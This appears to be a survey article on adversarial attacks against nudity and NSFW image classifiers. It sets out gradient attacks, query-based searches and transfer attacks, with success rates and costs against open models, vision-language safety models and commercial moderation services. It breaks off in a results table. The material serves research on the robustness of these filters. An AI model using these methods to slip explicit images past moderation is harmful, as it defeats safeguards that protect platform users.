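# Adversarial attacks on nudity and NSFW image classifiers

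## How nudity classifiers work and what counts as an attack

An NSFW classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely an image is to be "not safe for work". In work on nudity detection, the phrase means nude or sexually explicit images, though elsewhere it can also cover gore and other disturbing material. Social networks, dating apps and other services that publish users' pictures run these classifiers on uploads because human moderators are too slow and costly to check everything, and because the work exposes them to harmful material. An adversarial attack on an NSFW classifier alters an image so that the classifier passes it, even though a person would still recognise the nudity.

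The earliest automatic filters divided the number of skin-coloured pixels in an image by the total and treated a high ratio as a sign of explicit content (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*). The method was sensitive to lighting, handled the range of human skin colours poorly and could flag people in bikinis. Convolutional neural networks have since replaced it. They learn from labelled examples which visual patterns separate one class of image from another. The large platforms keep their models private and combine them with human reviewers, so outside researchers mostly study openly published models or moderation services that anyone can rent.

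### From upload to decision

A moderation system first decodes the uploaded file into a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values. It then resizes the grid to the size its neural network accepts. The network turns the grid into a score, and the site compares the score with a threshold, the value above which it treats an image as unsafe. Depending on the result, the site blocks the image, publishes it or queues it for a human reviewer.

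Yahoo's model *open_nsfw* is a convenient example because anyone can download and inspect it. Yahoo released it in September 2016, and its engineers knew of no other open-source model for the task, according to The Register's *Yahoo! couldn't! detect! hackers! in! its! network! but! can! spot! NSFW! smut!* The network is a thin version of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer design for image recognition, with half the usual number of filters (learned pattern detectors) in each layer. The engineers trained it first on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then on pornographic and harmless images that Yahoo did not release. Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1* lists 5,944,514 parameters and a size of 24 MB, which is small for an image network. In its description of *open_nsfw*, Yahoo acknowledges that a deeper network, or one with more filters, could be more accurate,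 but it chose the thin one to save computing time and memory.

Yahoo has discontinued the project, but a maintained port called Open-NSFW 2 documents what happens to an image before it reaches the network:

1. The software resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels.
2. It saves the result as a JPEG in memory and loads it again. The port's documentation calls this step "mysterious" and notes that it makes a real difference.
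3. It cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels.
4. It reorders the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-green-red and subtracts from each channel that channel's average over the training images.

The network then returns two probabilities, one for "safe" and one for "not safe".

These steps discard much of what a person would see on opening the original file. A 12-megapixel photograph shrinks to about 50,000 pixels, and the central cut removes roughly 23% of the resized picture's area. Preprocessing also affects the score. The port includes a simpler sequence, without the JPEG step or the cut, and a warning that its probabilities will differ. Two sites that run identical weights can therefore reach different decisions about the same upload.

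A score from *open_nsfw* lies between 0 and 1. Yahoo describes an image that scores below 0.2 as "likely to be safe with high probability" and one that scores above 0.8 as highly likely to be NSFW. Sites can divide the scores in between into their own levels. Yahoo guarantees no accuracy and advises each developer to choose a threshold by experiment, though people often repeat 0.2 and 0.8 as if they were settings. The developer collects images labelled according to the site's own rules and plots a ROC curve, which shows, for every threshold, the share of NSFW images that the model catches against the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Yahoo also recommends human moderators for edge cases. It limits the model's scope to pornographic images and excludes sketches and cartoons, so a nude photograph turned into a drawing falls outside what Yahoo built the model to detect.

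Every threshold involves a trade-off. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that a lower threshold in its moderation service will probably catch most inappropriate images but also flag harmless ones, while a higher threshold will leave some inappropriate images untagged. Human review softens the trade-off but takes labour. According to AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI*, customers can send reviewers either every image whose confidence score for a given label falls within a set range or a random percentage of all images.

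The review rule affects how far an attacker has to push a score. Suppose a site blocks everything above 0.8, publishes everything below 0.2 and sends the rest to reviewers. If a nude photograph scores 0.95, an alteration that lowers the score to 0.6 only sends it to a reviewer, who will probably reject it. If the alteration lowers the score to 0.1, the site publishes the photograph without review, unless it is picked for a random check. Experiments usually simplify these rules to a single threshold between "safe" and "unsafe".

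### Four designs

*Open_nsfw* is a whole-image classifier. It gives each image a single score, which doesn't indicate what part of the image raised it.

Body-part detectors, by contrast, return a label, a score and the coordinates of a bounding box for each part they find. The best-known open one is NudeNet, whose current version builds on YOLOv8, a fast object-detection network. Its 18 labels include exposed and covered breasts, buttocks and genitals, but also feet, bellies, armpits and faces. The detector doesn't classify the image as a whole, so the site has to write a rule for which labels, at which scores, make a picture unsafe. NudeNet's own sample output detects an exposed belly and a woman's face, which would pass under most rules. An attack on a detector succeeds if it suppresses every detection that the site's rule forbids, even if other detections remain.

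Earlier releases of NudeNet also included a whole-image classifier, so the name can mislead. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested that older model alongside seven other safety classifiers, and describes it as an Xception-type network trained from scratch on about 160,000 automatically labelled images. Results for the older classifier do not carry over to the current detector.

A third group of classifiers builds on CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP converts an image or a piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. Training brings the embeddings of a picture and its matching description closer together. A developer can turn CLIP into an NSFW classifier by measuring how close an image's embedding is to those of words such as "nude" and "sex". The safety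 filter that ships with the image generator Stable Diffusion compares images with 20 sensitive concepts in this way, using a preset threshold for each. Developers can also train a small network on top of the embeddings. LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data for AI, built such a detector, and NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* packages it for cleaning image collections. The added network is only about 20 MB because CLIP handles most of the image processing. It takes the 768 numbers of a CLIP embedding and returns a score from 0 to 1, with a default threshold of 0.5.

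Vision-language models are the newest of the four designs. They take an image and text as input and produce text, so an operator can paste in a written policy and ask whether the image breaks it. If the policy changes, the operator can change the prompt without retraining the model. However, the output depends on how the prompt is worded. When Qu and colleagues gave three differently worded prompts to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that drops with both missed and wrongly flagged images) ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 over 11 categories of unsafe content. They took a majority vote over the three answers and used a second language model to sort free-text replies into "safe", "unsafe" and "uncertain". They estimated that classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V took 50 minutes and cost $20, too slow and expensive for a large collection. Prices and speeds have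 changed since 2024, but a 24 MB network will remain far cheaper to run than a large general model.

The classifiers differ in what they flag as nudity, even on unaltered images. Riccio and colleagues ran 3,173 painted and photographed nudes from the online collection WikiArt through three open classifiers. The port of *open_nsfw* flagged 35.8%, NudeNet 8.0%, and a model from the dating app Bumble 7.4%. A picture that a model didn't flag before it was altered cannot count as a successful attack on that model, so every experiment must first check the unaltered image.

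### What commercial services return

A site can send each upload to a commercial service and act on the result instead of running its own model. OpenAI, Amazon and Google all offer such services, but their outputs take different forms. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) had to reduce all three to a yes-or-no decision to compare them.

| Service | Reply for an image | What Alecci and colleagues counted as "unsafe" |
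|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | One overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category | The overall flag |
| Amazon Rekognition | Labels from a three-level hierarchy, each with a confidence score | Any label at all |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | A likelihood word for each of five categories | "Likely" or "very likely" in any category considered |

OpenAI's service is free and, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, is based on GPT-4o, which handles both text and images. It still returns the kind of output a conventional classifier does. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists flags and scores but no written explanation of the decision. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, suggests using the overall flag for a first decision and the category scores for tasks such as filling a human-review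 queue.

Amazon omits labels whose confidence score falls below a cut-off, which is 50% by default, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*. Google gives no numbers and instead grades five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", according to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*. An attacker who studies the replies therefore learns less from Google than from a service that reports a finely graded score, because a small drop in the model's confidence may not change the rating.

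The meaning of "unsafe" differs slightly across the three rows of the table. Amazon's labels include mild ones, such as one for women's swimwear and underwear, and under the any-label rule an altered photograph passes only when it has no labels left. A real site might block only photographs with explicit labels, and an attack on that site would only have to remove those labels.

### What the attacker wants

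The person who uploads the altered image wants other people to understand what it shows. Blurring a photograph enough will get it past any classifier, but then there is nothing left to see. The alteration can be almost as obvious as the uploader likes, since viewers may put up with a strange tint, visible grain or a photographic negative.

Most research on adversarial examples sets a stricter condition, which is that the attacker's perturbation, a change to the pixel values, is meant to be imperceptible. Qu and colleagues state the problem in its usual form, where an image *x* has the correct label *y* and a model with parameters θ has error *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) on that image. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) as large as possible while the size of δ stays below a small limit ε. In their experiments ε was 0.01 and applied to each value separately, so no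 colour value in any pixel could change by more than that. If the values run from 0 to 1, this is about two and a half steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, and a viewer would be unlikely to notice.

The imperceptible attack is suited to cases where a person might inspect the image and become suspicious. Researchers can also use it to test how stable a model is. However, someone trying to post a nude photograph does not necessarily need the changes to be imperceptible. Results under this strict condition show that a model can fail on an image that looks unchanged, but not how it behaves under a transformation. A transformation is an ordinary edit, such as blur or conversion to greyscale, that is not computed against any model and can change the pixels by far more than ε.

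Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how much the model's error would rise or fall if each pixel value changed slightly. Openly published classifiers such as *open_nsfw* and LAION's detector allow this, although a site may keep its threshold secret. OpenAI did not make GPT-4V's gradients available, so Qu and colleagues had to leave it out of their white-box tests.

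A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. Such an attacker may send many versions of an image to a service and keep those that lower the score. They can also compute a perturbation on a substitute model and hope it works on the real one, though Alecci and colleagues point to earlier findings that this transfer weakens when the two models differ in training data or architecture. A third method is to edit the picture and upload it. The study by Alecci and colleagues covers this method, which requires no knowledge of the target and no skill beyond using an image editor.

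### Measuring success

The main measure of an attack is the attack success rate: of the images that the classifier flagged before alteration, the share that pass after it. In the notation of Alecci and colleagues, *f*(*x*) is the decision on an image *x*, and *T*(*x*) is the image after transformation *T*. The rate is then

attack success rate of *T* = (number of images with *f*(*x*) = unsafe and *f*(*T*(*x*)) = safe) ÷ (number of images with *f*(*x*) = unsafe).

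They use each service's own first decision as the baseline and ignore the labels that came with the image collection. This separates failures caused by an attack from ordinary mistakes, where the classifier never recognised the image as nude.

The attack success rate counts only images that the classifier flagged before alteration, so it leaves out those the classifier already missed. Suppose a site tests its classifier on 1,000 nude images, and the classifier flags 900 and misses 100. The testers then alter all the images in the same way, and 90 of the 900 now pass. The attack success rate is 90 ÷ 900, or 10%, but the classifier now misses 190 of the 1,000 images, or 19%, assuming that the first 100 still pass (a few might not, since an edit can also raise a score). Under the same assumption, a much worse classifier that flags only 200 of the 1,000 images at first and loses 10 of those to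 the same edit has an attack success rate of 5%, yet it misses 810 images. An attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much nudity gets through unless it is reported with the number of images flagged at the start.

Robust accuracy is the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly after they are altered. Qu and colleagues define it as one minus the attack success rate. In the invented example, where every image is nude, 810 of 900 images remain flagged, so robust accuracy is 90% and the attack success rate is 10%. The two measures are no longer comparable in this way when a collection also includes harmless images. Qu and colleagues attacked correctly classified images of both kinds, so their figure combines unsafe images that the model wrongly passed after alteration with harmless images that it wrongly flagged. Only the first kind of error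 helps someone who wants to post a nude photograph. A robust accuracy of 60% in their study would therefore not be equivalent to an attack success rate of 40% in the study by Alecci and colleagues.

Neither measure accounts for how badly the alteration damaged the picture. A common measure of that damage is MS-SSIM, the multi-scale structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images at several levels of detail. A value of 1 means the images are identical. Alecci and colleagues use it to compare different kinds of edit, because a given strength of blur has no natural equivalent amount of noise. They set a minimum similarity, choose for each image the strongest tested version of the edit that meets it, and count how many of those versions get past the classifier. Lowering the minimum allows stronger edits, which raises the attack success rate.

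MS-SSIM only approximates whether a person would still recognise the content. A photographic negative swaps light and dark, so it scores low on structural similarity to the original, although most people can tell what it shows. Alecci and colleagues report their results for fixed edits of this kind without a similarity limit. The score can also be too high. A small opaque patch over the exposed part of a body leaves nearly all of the picture's structure intact, so the similarity stays high, but the image may no longer show nudity.

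## Experiments with full access to the model

White-box attacks rely on gradients, which measure how the model's error changes with each weight or pixel. Developers use gradients during training to adjust the weights and reduce the error, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

If the gradient is +0.3 for the red value of one pixel and −0.1 for its green value, a small increase in red raises the error by 0.3 times the increase, and a small decrease in green raises it by 0.1 times the decrease. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every value in the image. These estimates are accurate only for small changes, because the gradient changes as the image does.

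The aim is again to find the perturbation δ within the limit ε that most increases the error *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*). For a nude photograph correctly labelled "unsafe", a larger error means a lower NSFW score. The limit applies to each pixel value separately, so if the gradient stayed constant, the best perturbation would increase every value with a positive gradient by ε and decrease every value with a negative gradient by ε.

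### Three gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes this move once:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the error with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only whether each component is positive or negative. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where an imperceptible perturbation changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a picture. The attacker also has to clip any value that leaves the valid range, such as 0 to 255, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). FGSM is fast because it needs only one gradient, but it doesn't account for how the gradient changes as the image changes.

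Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Whenever a value has moved more than ε from where it started, the method pulls it back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. PGD can succeed more often than FGSM under the same limit but takes longer to run, according to *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023). PGD does not guarantee the best possible perturbation, so if a run fails, a better attack may still succeed within the same limit.

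DeepFool moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary, where the classifier's label switches from "unsafe" to "safe". It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, calculates the smallest change that would reach the boundary, applies it, and repeats the process from the new image. Because it tends to stop just past the boundary, its perturbations can be very small. Researchers who set a fixed limit on perturbation size count the attack as a success only if it can cross the boundary within that limit.

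### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why direction matters so much. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "unsafe". An input of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.02, some positive and some negative, and each value may move by 0.01. Each move then shifts the total by 0.0002. If the attacker matches every move to the sign of its weight, the shifts all point the same way:

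150,528 × 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 30

If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel out. The typical result, measured as one standard deviation, grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.08

The aligned perturbation therefore changes the total about 388 times as much as the random one, although both change every value by the same amount. If an image has a total of 5, a standard conversion gives a 99.3% probability that it is unsafe. Random changes would barely affect that probability, while aligned changes could lower the total to −25 and the probability to almost zero. DeepFool would need to change each value by only about 0.0017, a sixth of the allowance, to reach the boundary.

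Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this linear model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the networks it examined were markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The arithmetic still explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain why real networks fail.

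### Random noise and gradient attacks on seven classifiers

Qu and colleagues ran all three attacks on seven open classifiers. Four of them use CLIP: Q16, which flags "morally negative" images; MultiHeaded, which has separate outputs for five kinds of unsafe content; Stable Diffusion's safety filter; and LAION's detector. The other three were the older NudeNet classifier and two vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, each with about 7 billion parameters.

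For each classifier, the researchers drew 500 images that it had classified correctly, and repeated the draw three times. They tested real photographs and AI-generated pictures separately. PGD and DeepFool ran for at most 100 steps within the limit of 0.01.

Qu and colleagues used a different objective for the vision-language models, because pushing such a model away from the answer "the image is safe" could produce text unrelated to safety. They chose the opposite answer as a target and adjusted the image to make that answer more likely. They counted an attack as successful when their second language model, which sorted the replies, recorded the opposite decision.

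The table gives robust accuracy on real photographs, and the last column gives the average for AI-generated images. Both averages include the three attacks and random noise.

| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average, photographs | Average, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 | 0.357 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 | 0.408 |
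| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.413 | 0.355 |
| LAION detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 | 0.444 |
| NudeNet (older classifier) | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 | 0.290 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 | 0.666 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 | 0.563 | 0.634 |

Random noise hardly affected the five conventional classifiers, which scored between 0.999 and 1.000 on both kinds of image. PGD under the same limit reduced all five scores to about zero. This difference between random and aligned changes is expected from the linear example.

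Much stronger random noise can affect a classifier's confidence. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a study of how to remove unwanted content from image generators, added increasing noise to generated images before running NudeNet on them. NudeNet's confidence fell from 0.77 without noise to 0.68 at a noise level of 0.05, 0.51 at 0.10 and 0.25 at 0.15. Whether such a drop changes the classifier's decision also depends on the threshold.

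NudeNet had the lowest average of the seven, and a perfect score on the noise test inflates even that figure. Its robust accuracy on photographs averages about 0.07 across only the three gradient attacks. An attacker can choose the most effective method, so the lowest figure in each row is a better guide to security than the average. The conventional classifiers differ little by that measure.

Most of the classifiers did worse on AI-generated images, with InstructBLIP the exception. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers tended to be less confident about these images even before perturbation, which puts the images closer to the decision boundary. The same perturbation also tended to increase the error more on AI-generated images than on real ones.

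NudeNet's result concerns sexual content, but the vision-language models were tested on 11 categories, including hate, violence and spam, and their published figures combine all 11. These figures also combine safe and unsafe images, so LLaVA's 0.712 is not the share of nude photographs it would still detect after a PGD attack.

### Are large pretrained models more robust?

Qu and colleagues conclude that building on a large pretrained model makes a classifier more robust than training a small one from scratch. Their averages fit this conclusion: NudeNet was the least robust, followed by the CLIP-based classifiers, and the vision-language models were the most robust. But the classifiers also differ in design, training data and the content they detect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. Under PGD, the CLIP-based models did no better than NudeNet in practice.

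The results for the vision-language models give another reason for doubt. On photographs, DeepFool reduced LLaVA's score to 0.458, while PGD left it at 0.712. PGD could use the whole perturbation allowance and up to 100 steps, so it should have found perturbations at least as damaging. It also did little better than FGSM, which takes only one step and left the score at 0.784. The most likely explanation is that PGD was poorly suited to these models, in which case 0.712 overstates LLaVA's robustness.

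In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked the same 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA with a stronger procedure. They used a refined form of PGD with several correct answers as starting labels, set aside the images on which the model had already failed, and attacked the rest again at higher numerical precision. For question answering, they added attacks aimed at particular wrong answers. On VQAv2, a set of questions about images, LLaVA's accuracy dropped from 74.5% to 2.9% when each pixel value could change by at most 2/255 (about 0.008), a slightly tighter limit than Qu and colleagues used. At 4/255, accuracy dropped to zero.

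LLaVA's collapse on VQAv2 undermines the idea that the model's size protects it from small perturbations. It doesn't prove that LLaVA would fail just as badly at moderation, because the two tasks are not equally hard to attack. Any wrong answer counts as a success in question answering, whereas an attack on a safety classifier has to produce one specific decision.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) traces the weakness mainly to the vision encoder, which converts an image into numbers for the language model. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, which also underlies four of the classifiers that PGD defeated in the tests by Qu and colleagues. A larger language model placed after a fragile encoder still depends on that encoder's output.

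This also makes another of Qu and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They fine-tuned LLaVA on their own labelled images, which they said included no attacked ones. On held-out images, the fine-tuned model had a robust accuracy of 0.926 under PGD and 0.936 under DeepFool. Such a large gain from ordinary training is surprising, because Malik and colleagues found that training a standard LLaVA on attacked images made it worse on both altered and unaltered ones. Fine-tuning may have moved images further from the decision boundary. It may also have made the model so confident that its error barely changes with small edits, which gives a gradient attack little information for finding a successful perturbation even if one exists. Telling these explanations apart would require an attack designed for the fine-tuned model.

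Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, checked in three ways that their attack was strong enough. They allowed very large changes to the image and confirmed that accuracy fell to zero, as it should if the attack works properly. They also ran the attack for more steps, which made little further difference, and tried a black-box attack, which uses no gradients. If the black-box attack had done better, the gradients would probably have been misleading. They ran these checks on image-similarity tests, but the same checks would be useful for attacks on LLaVA as a safety classifier.

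### A direct test on pornographic images

Croce and colleagues also attacked LAION's detector, but reported the results for pornographic images separately. They allowed changes of up to 8/255, about three times the limit Qu and colleagues used. The attack reduced the detector's accuracy on unsafe images to 0%.

In a repeat of the experiment with less information, the attacker had the CLIP encoder but knew nothing about the small network that LAION had trained on top of it. For each unsafe image, the attack adjusted the pixels to move the image's embedding closer to those of 16 harmless pictures. The share of unsafe images that the detector caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%, an attack success rate of roughly 72%.

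This is stronger evidence about nudity filters than the pooled results, because every successful attack got a pornographic image past the classifier. It also matters for sites that build a private classifier on a public encoder, because keeping the final layers secret reduced the number of images that got through, but most still did.

### Newer safety models

Developers have since trained vision-language models specifically for moderation. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) tests one of Meta's models, which screens conversations that contain images. The researchers ran PGD on 100 harmful conversations. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack raised the share of user prompts that the model wrongly classified as safe from 21% to 70%. Assuming the model still missed every prompt it had missed before, about 62% of the prompts it had originally flagged got through.

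Removing the limit on changes to the image raised the share only to 82%, perhaps because the accompanying text still revealed some of the harm. The model was much harder to fool when it classified the chatbot's reply instead. Its error rate rose from 6% to 22% at 8/255 and to 27% with no limit. An upload filter for nude photographs has no chatbot reply to classify, so the results for prompts are more relevant to it, though the conversations covered many kinds of harm besides sexual content.

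LlavaGuard is closer to an ordinary upload filter. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a family of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that judge images against an adjustable safety policy. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision, ShieldVLM, a version of LlavaGuard and a related model built on Qwen. The attacks were meant to make the models flag harmless images as unsafe.

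The attack moved each image's embedding towards those of a varied collection of unsafe images and made the answer "unsafe" more likely. With perturbation limits of 8/255 and 16/255, 70% to 86% of attacks succeeded when the images were paired with realistic user requests that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations. In a separate test, they made LlavaGuard label harmless images specifically as sexual content 77.3% of the time.

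These figures show how much a robustness score depends on the attack, though they don't show how often a nude photograph would pass, because moving an image into the "unsafe" class may be easier or harder than moving it out. Three earlier methods succeeded against Llama Guard 3 Vision between 59% and 69% of the time, while the new one reached 83% with the same images and the same perturbation limit of 16/255. The attacks that Qu and colleagues used on LLaVA could fall short of the best possible ones by a similar margin.

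Google's ShieldGemma 2 is a 4-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Its published evaluation compares accuracy on benchmark images and includes no gradient attack, so it can't show whether the model would withstand PGD. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) calls the model robust and describes "adversarial" training data, but by this it means borderline images that Google generated from prompts an earlier ShieldGemma model had misjudged, taking a larger model's verdict as the reference. Training on these images improved the F1 score for dangerous and violent content but left the score for sexual content at 88.6%.

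When Shi and colleagues tried perturbations computed for one of their four models on the other three, only 0.7% to 3.7% worked. They attribute the low success rate to the models' different vision encoders. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a site uses would have much less useful information than the attacker in Croce and colleagues' experiment, who had the right encoder and lacked only the final layers.

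## Experiments that search by querying a commercial service

An attacker who doesn't have the weights of a commercial service's model can still send the service one altered version of a picture after another, looking for one that passes. Each image sent is a query. Researchers compare these searches mainly by how many queries they need, since queries cost money and a service can limit them.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

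If the service returns a numerical score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trial. The simplest method, called finite differences, tests one pixel value at a time. The attacker raises the value by a small amount *h*, lowers it by the same amount, and queries both versions. If *g* is the score and *e*ᵢ is an image that is 1 at value *i* and 0 everywhere else, then

slope at value *i* ≈ (*g*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *g*(*x* − *h*·*e*ᵢ)) ÷ 2*h*

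The slopes for all the values form an estimated gradient, which can replace the real one in FGSM or PGD. However, one estimate for a 224-by-224 colour image takes 301,056 queries, two for each value, and PGD needs a new estimate at every step.

In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (2018), Bhagoji, He and colleagues reduced the number of queries by changing a random group of values together and giving each value the group's average slope. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues instead added and subtracted patterns of random noise, and weighted each pattern by the difference it made to the score.

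Such estimates are crude, but they only need more correct signs than wrong ones. In the linear example above, a perturbation with every sign correct changed the total by 30. If 60% of the signs are correct, those changes lower the total by 18 and the wrong ones raise it by 12. The net decrease of 6 is still enough to push a total of 5 below zero.

In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) described an even simpler search that doesn't use the gradient. It adds a random direction to the image and keeps the change if the score falls. Otherwise, it tries subtracting that direction. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, adding or subtracting lowered the score for 73% of single-pixel directions and 98% of smooth patterns spread across the picture. With smooth patterns, the search succeeded on 97.8% of images after an average of 1,283 queries.

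### Working from the decision alone

A service that returns only a verdict gives the attacker much less information. Most small changes to a flagged image leave it flagged, so the attacker can't tell from the reply whether they helped.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack. It starts with an image that the model labels differently from the original picture, such as random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original. At each step it tries a random move along the decision boundary and a small move towards the original, and keeps them only if the label still differs. On ResNet-50 the final perturbations were nearly as small as DeepFool's. The attack used about 1.2 million queries per image to achieve this, although far fewer were enough to make the changes almost imperceptible.

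Brendel and colleagues then tried the attack on two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. One identifies more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The researchers did not give the attack the confidence scores that Clarifai returned. The attack succeeded on a few selected pictures, but most needed larger perturbations than the research models had required, and some showed slight noise. The researchers gave examples but no success rate, so this experiment shows only that the method can work on a commercial model.

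Ilyas and colleagues measured how the number of queries an attack needs rises as the replies become less informative. They tried to make an ImageNet classifier give each image a randomly chosen wrong label, and changed no pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
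| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the researchers had only labels, they added random noise to the image many times and used how often the target label remained as a substitute for a score. Forcing one particular label out of 1,000 is harder than flipping a nudity filter's two-way decision, so these query counts are probably higher than an attack on a filter would need.

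They also made Google Cloud Vision's general labelling service identify a photograph of skiers as a dog. Guo and colleagues later attacked the same service with 50 pictures and removed the top three labels from about 70% of them within 5,000 queries each, which cost $7.50 per picture at Google's price then. Neither experiment involved nudity. Ilyas and colleagues mentioned Clarifai's nudity model only as an example of pricing. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a million-query attack would cost $2,400.

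### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker can avoid most queries by computing a perturbation on a substitute model and sending only the finished image to the real service. The perturbation follows the substitute's gradient, so its effect on the target depends on how closely the two models' gradients agree. In the linear example, the decision would change if the gradients agreed on 60% of the signs. At 55% the total would move by only 3, too little to change the decision, and at 50% the perturbation would do no better than random noise.

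Models trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar patterns, so attacks computed on one can transfer to another. Different training data or a different architecture can make models rely on different patterns, so fewer of their gradient signs agree. In tests by Bhagoji and colleagues on models that read handwritten digits, perturbations computed on two substitutes together fooled a third model 95.0% of the time. When they added a substitute with no convolutional layers, the rate fell to 73.5%. They suggested that its gradients pointed in very different directions from the others.

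Transfer has been less reliable on commercial services. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of perturbations aimed at a specific label transferred. The white-box studies described above suggest that attacks transfer much better when the model used to create them shares the target's encoder.

### A test on Clarifai's nudity model

Bhagoji and colleagues attacked Clarifai's NSFW model. They collected public images indexed under terms such as "erotic" and chose 30 that resembled Clarifai's own samples and that they judged clearly NSFW. The model flagged only 21 of the 30. The researchers estimated gradients from the model's scores and changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

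With their first settings, 16 of the 21 images passed, an attack success rate of 76.2%. They then adjusted the settings for the five failures and got four more through, raising the rate to 95.2%. Successful attacks took an average of 228 queries and roughly a minute per image. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted, 228 queries would cost about 55 cents.

The higher figure applies to an attacker who can keep trying until an image passes, while the lower one is a better estimate of how well a fixed method works. Both come from a very small sample. An attacker would not have needed to alter the nine images that Clarifai failed to flag.

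### Searching within the person's outline

In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment on the pornography detectors of five cloud companies. They applied two search attacks to 100 pornographic images, and also tested simple edits such as noise and greyscale.

Both searches change only the pixels that belong to the person, which a separate network identifies by assigning every pixel to an object class. Li and colleagues expected these pixels to affect the classification most, so restricting the search to them would waste fewer queries. They tested this on 100 animal photographs. Even when they altered the entire background, one of the test models still classified about 60% of the pictures correctly, and strong changes to the animal generally had more effect than changes elsewhere. With milder changes, altering pixels scattered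 across the whole picture worked better than altering those on the animal. On the pornography detectors, though, changing the person's pixels was much more effective than changing random ones.

The local search starts from the original picture. It tries changes to a random batch of the person's pixels, keeps those that lower the score most, and repeats with a new batch. The boundary method starts by painting over the whole person with the average background colour, so that no nudity is visible. It then restores the original pixels in batches, each time choosing the batch that raises the score least, and stops before the detector flags the image again. Despite its name, this method uses scores wherever the service returns them.

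| Service | Images flagged at the start, out of 100 | Local search: success | Local search: median queries | Boundary method: success | Boundary method: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 54 | 54% | 50 | 80% | 990 |
| Google | 90 | not tested | – | 78% | 660 |
| Baidu | 95 | 34% | 350 | 46% | 1,710 |
| Alibaba | 67 | 19% | 618 | 36% | 240 |

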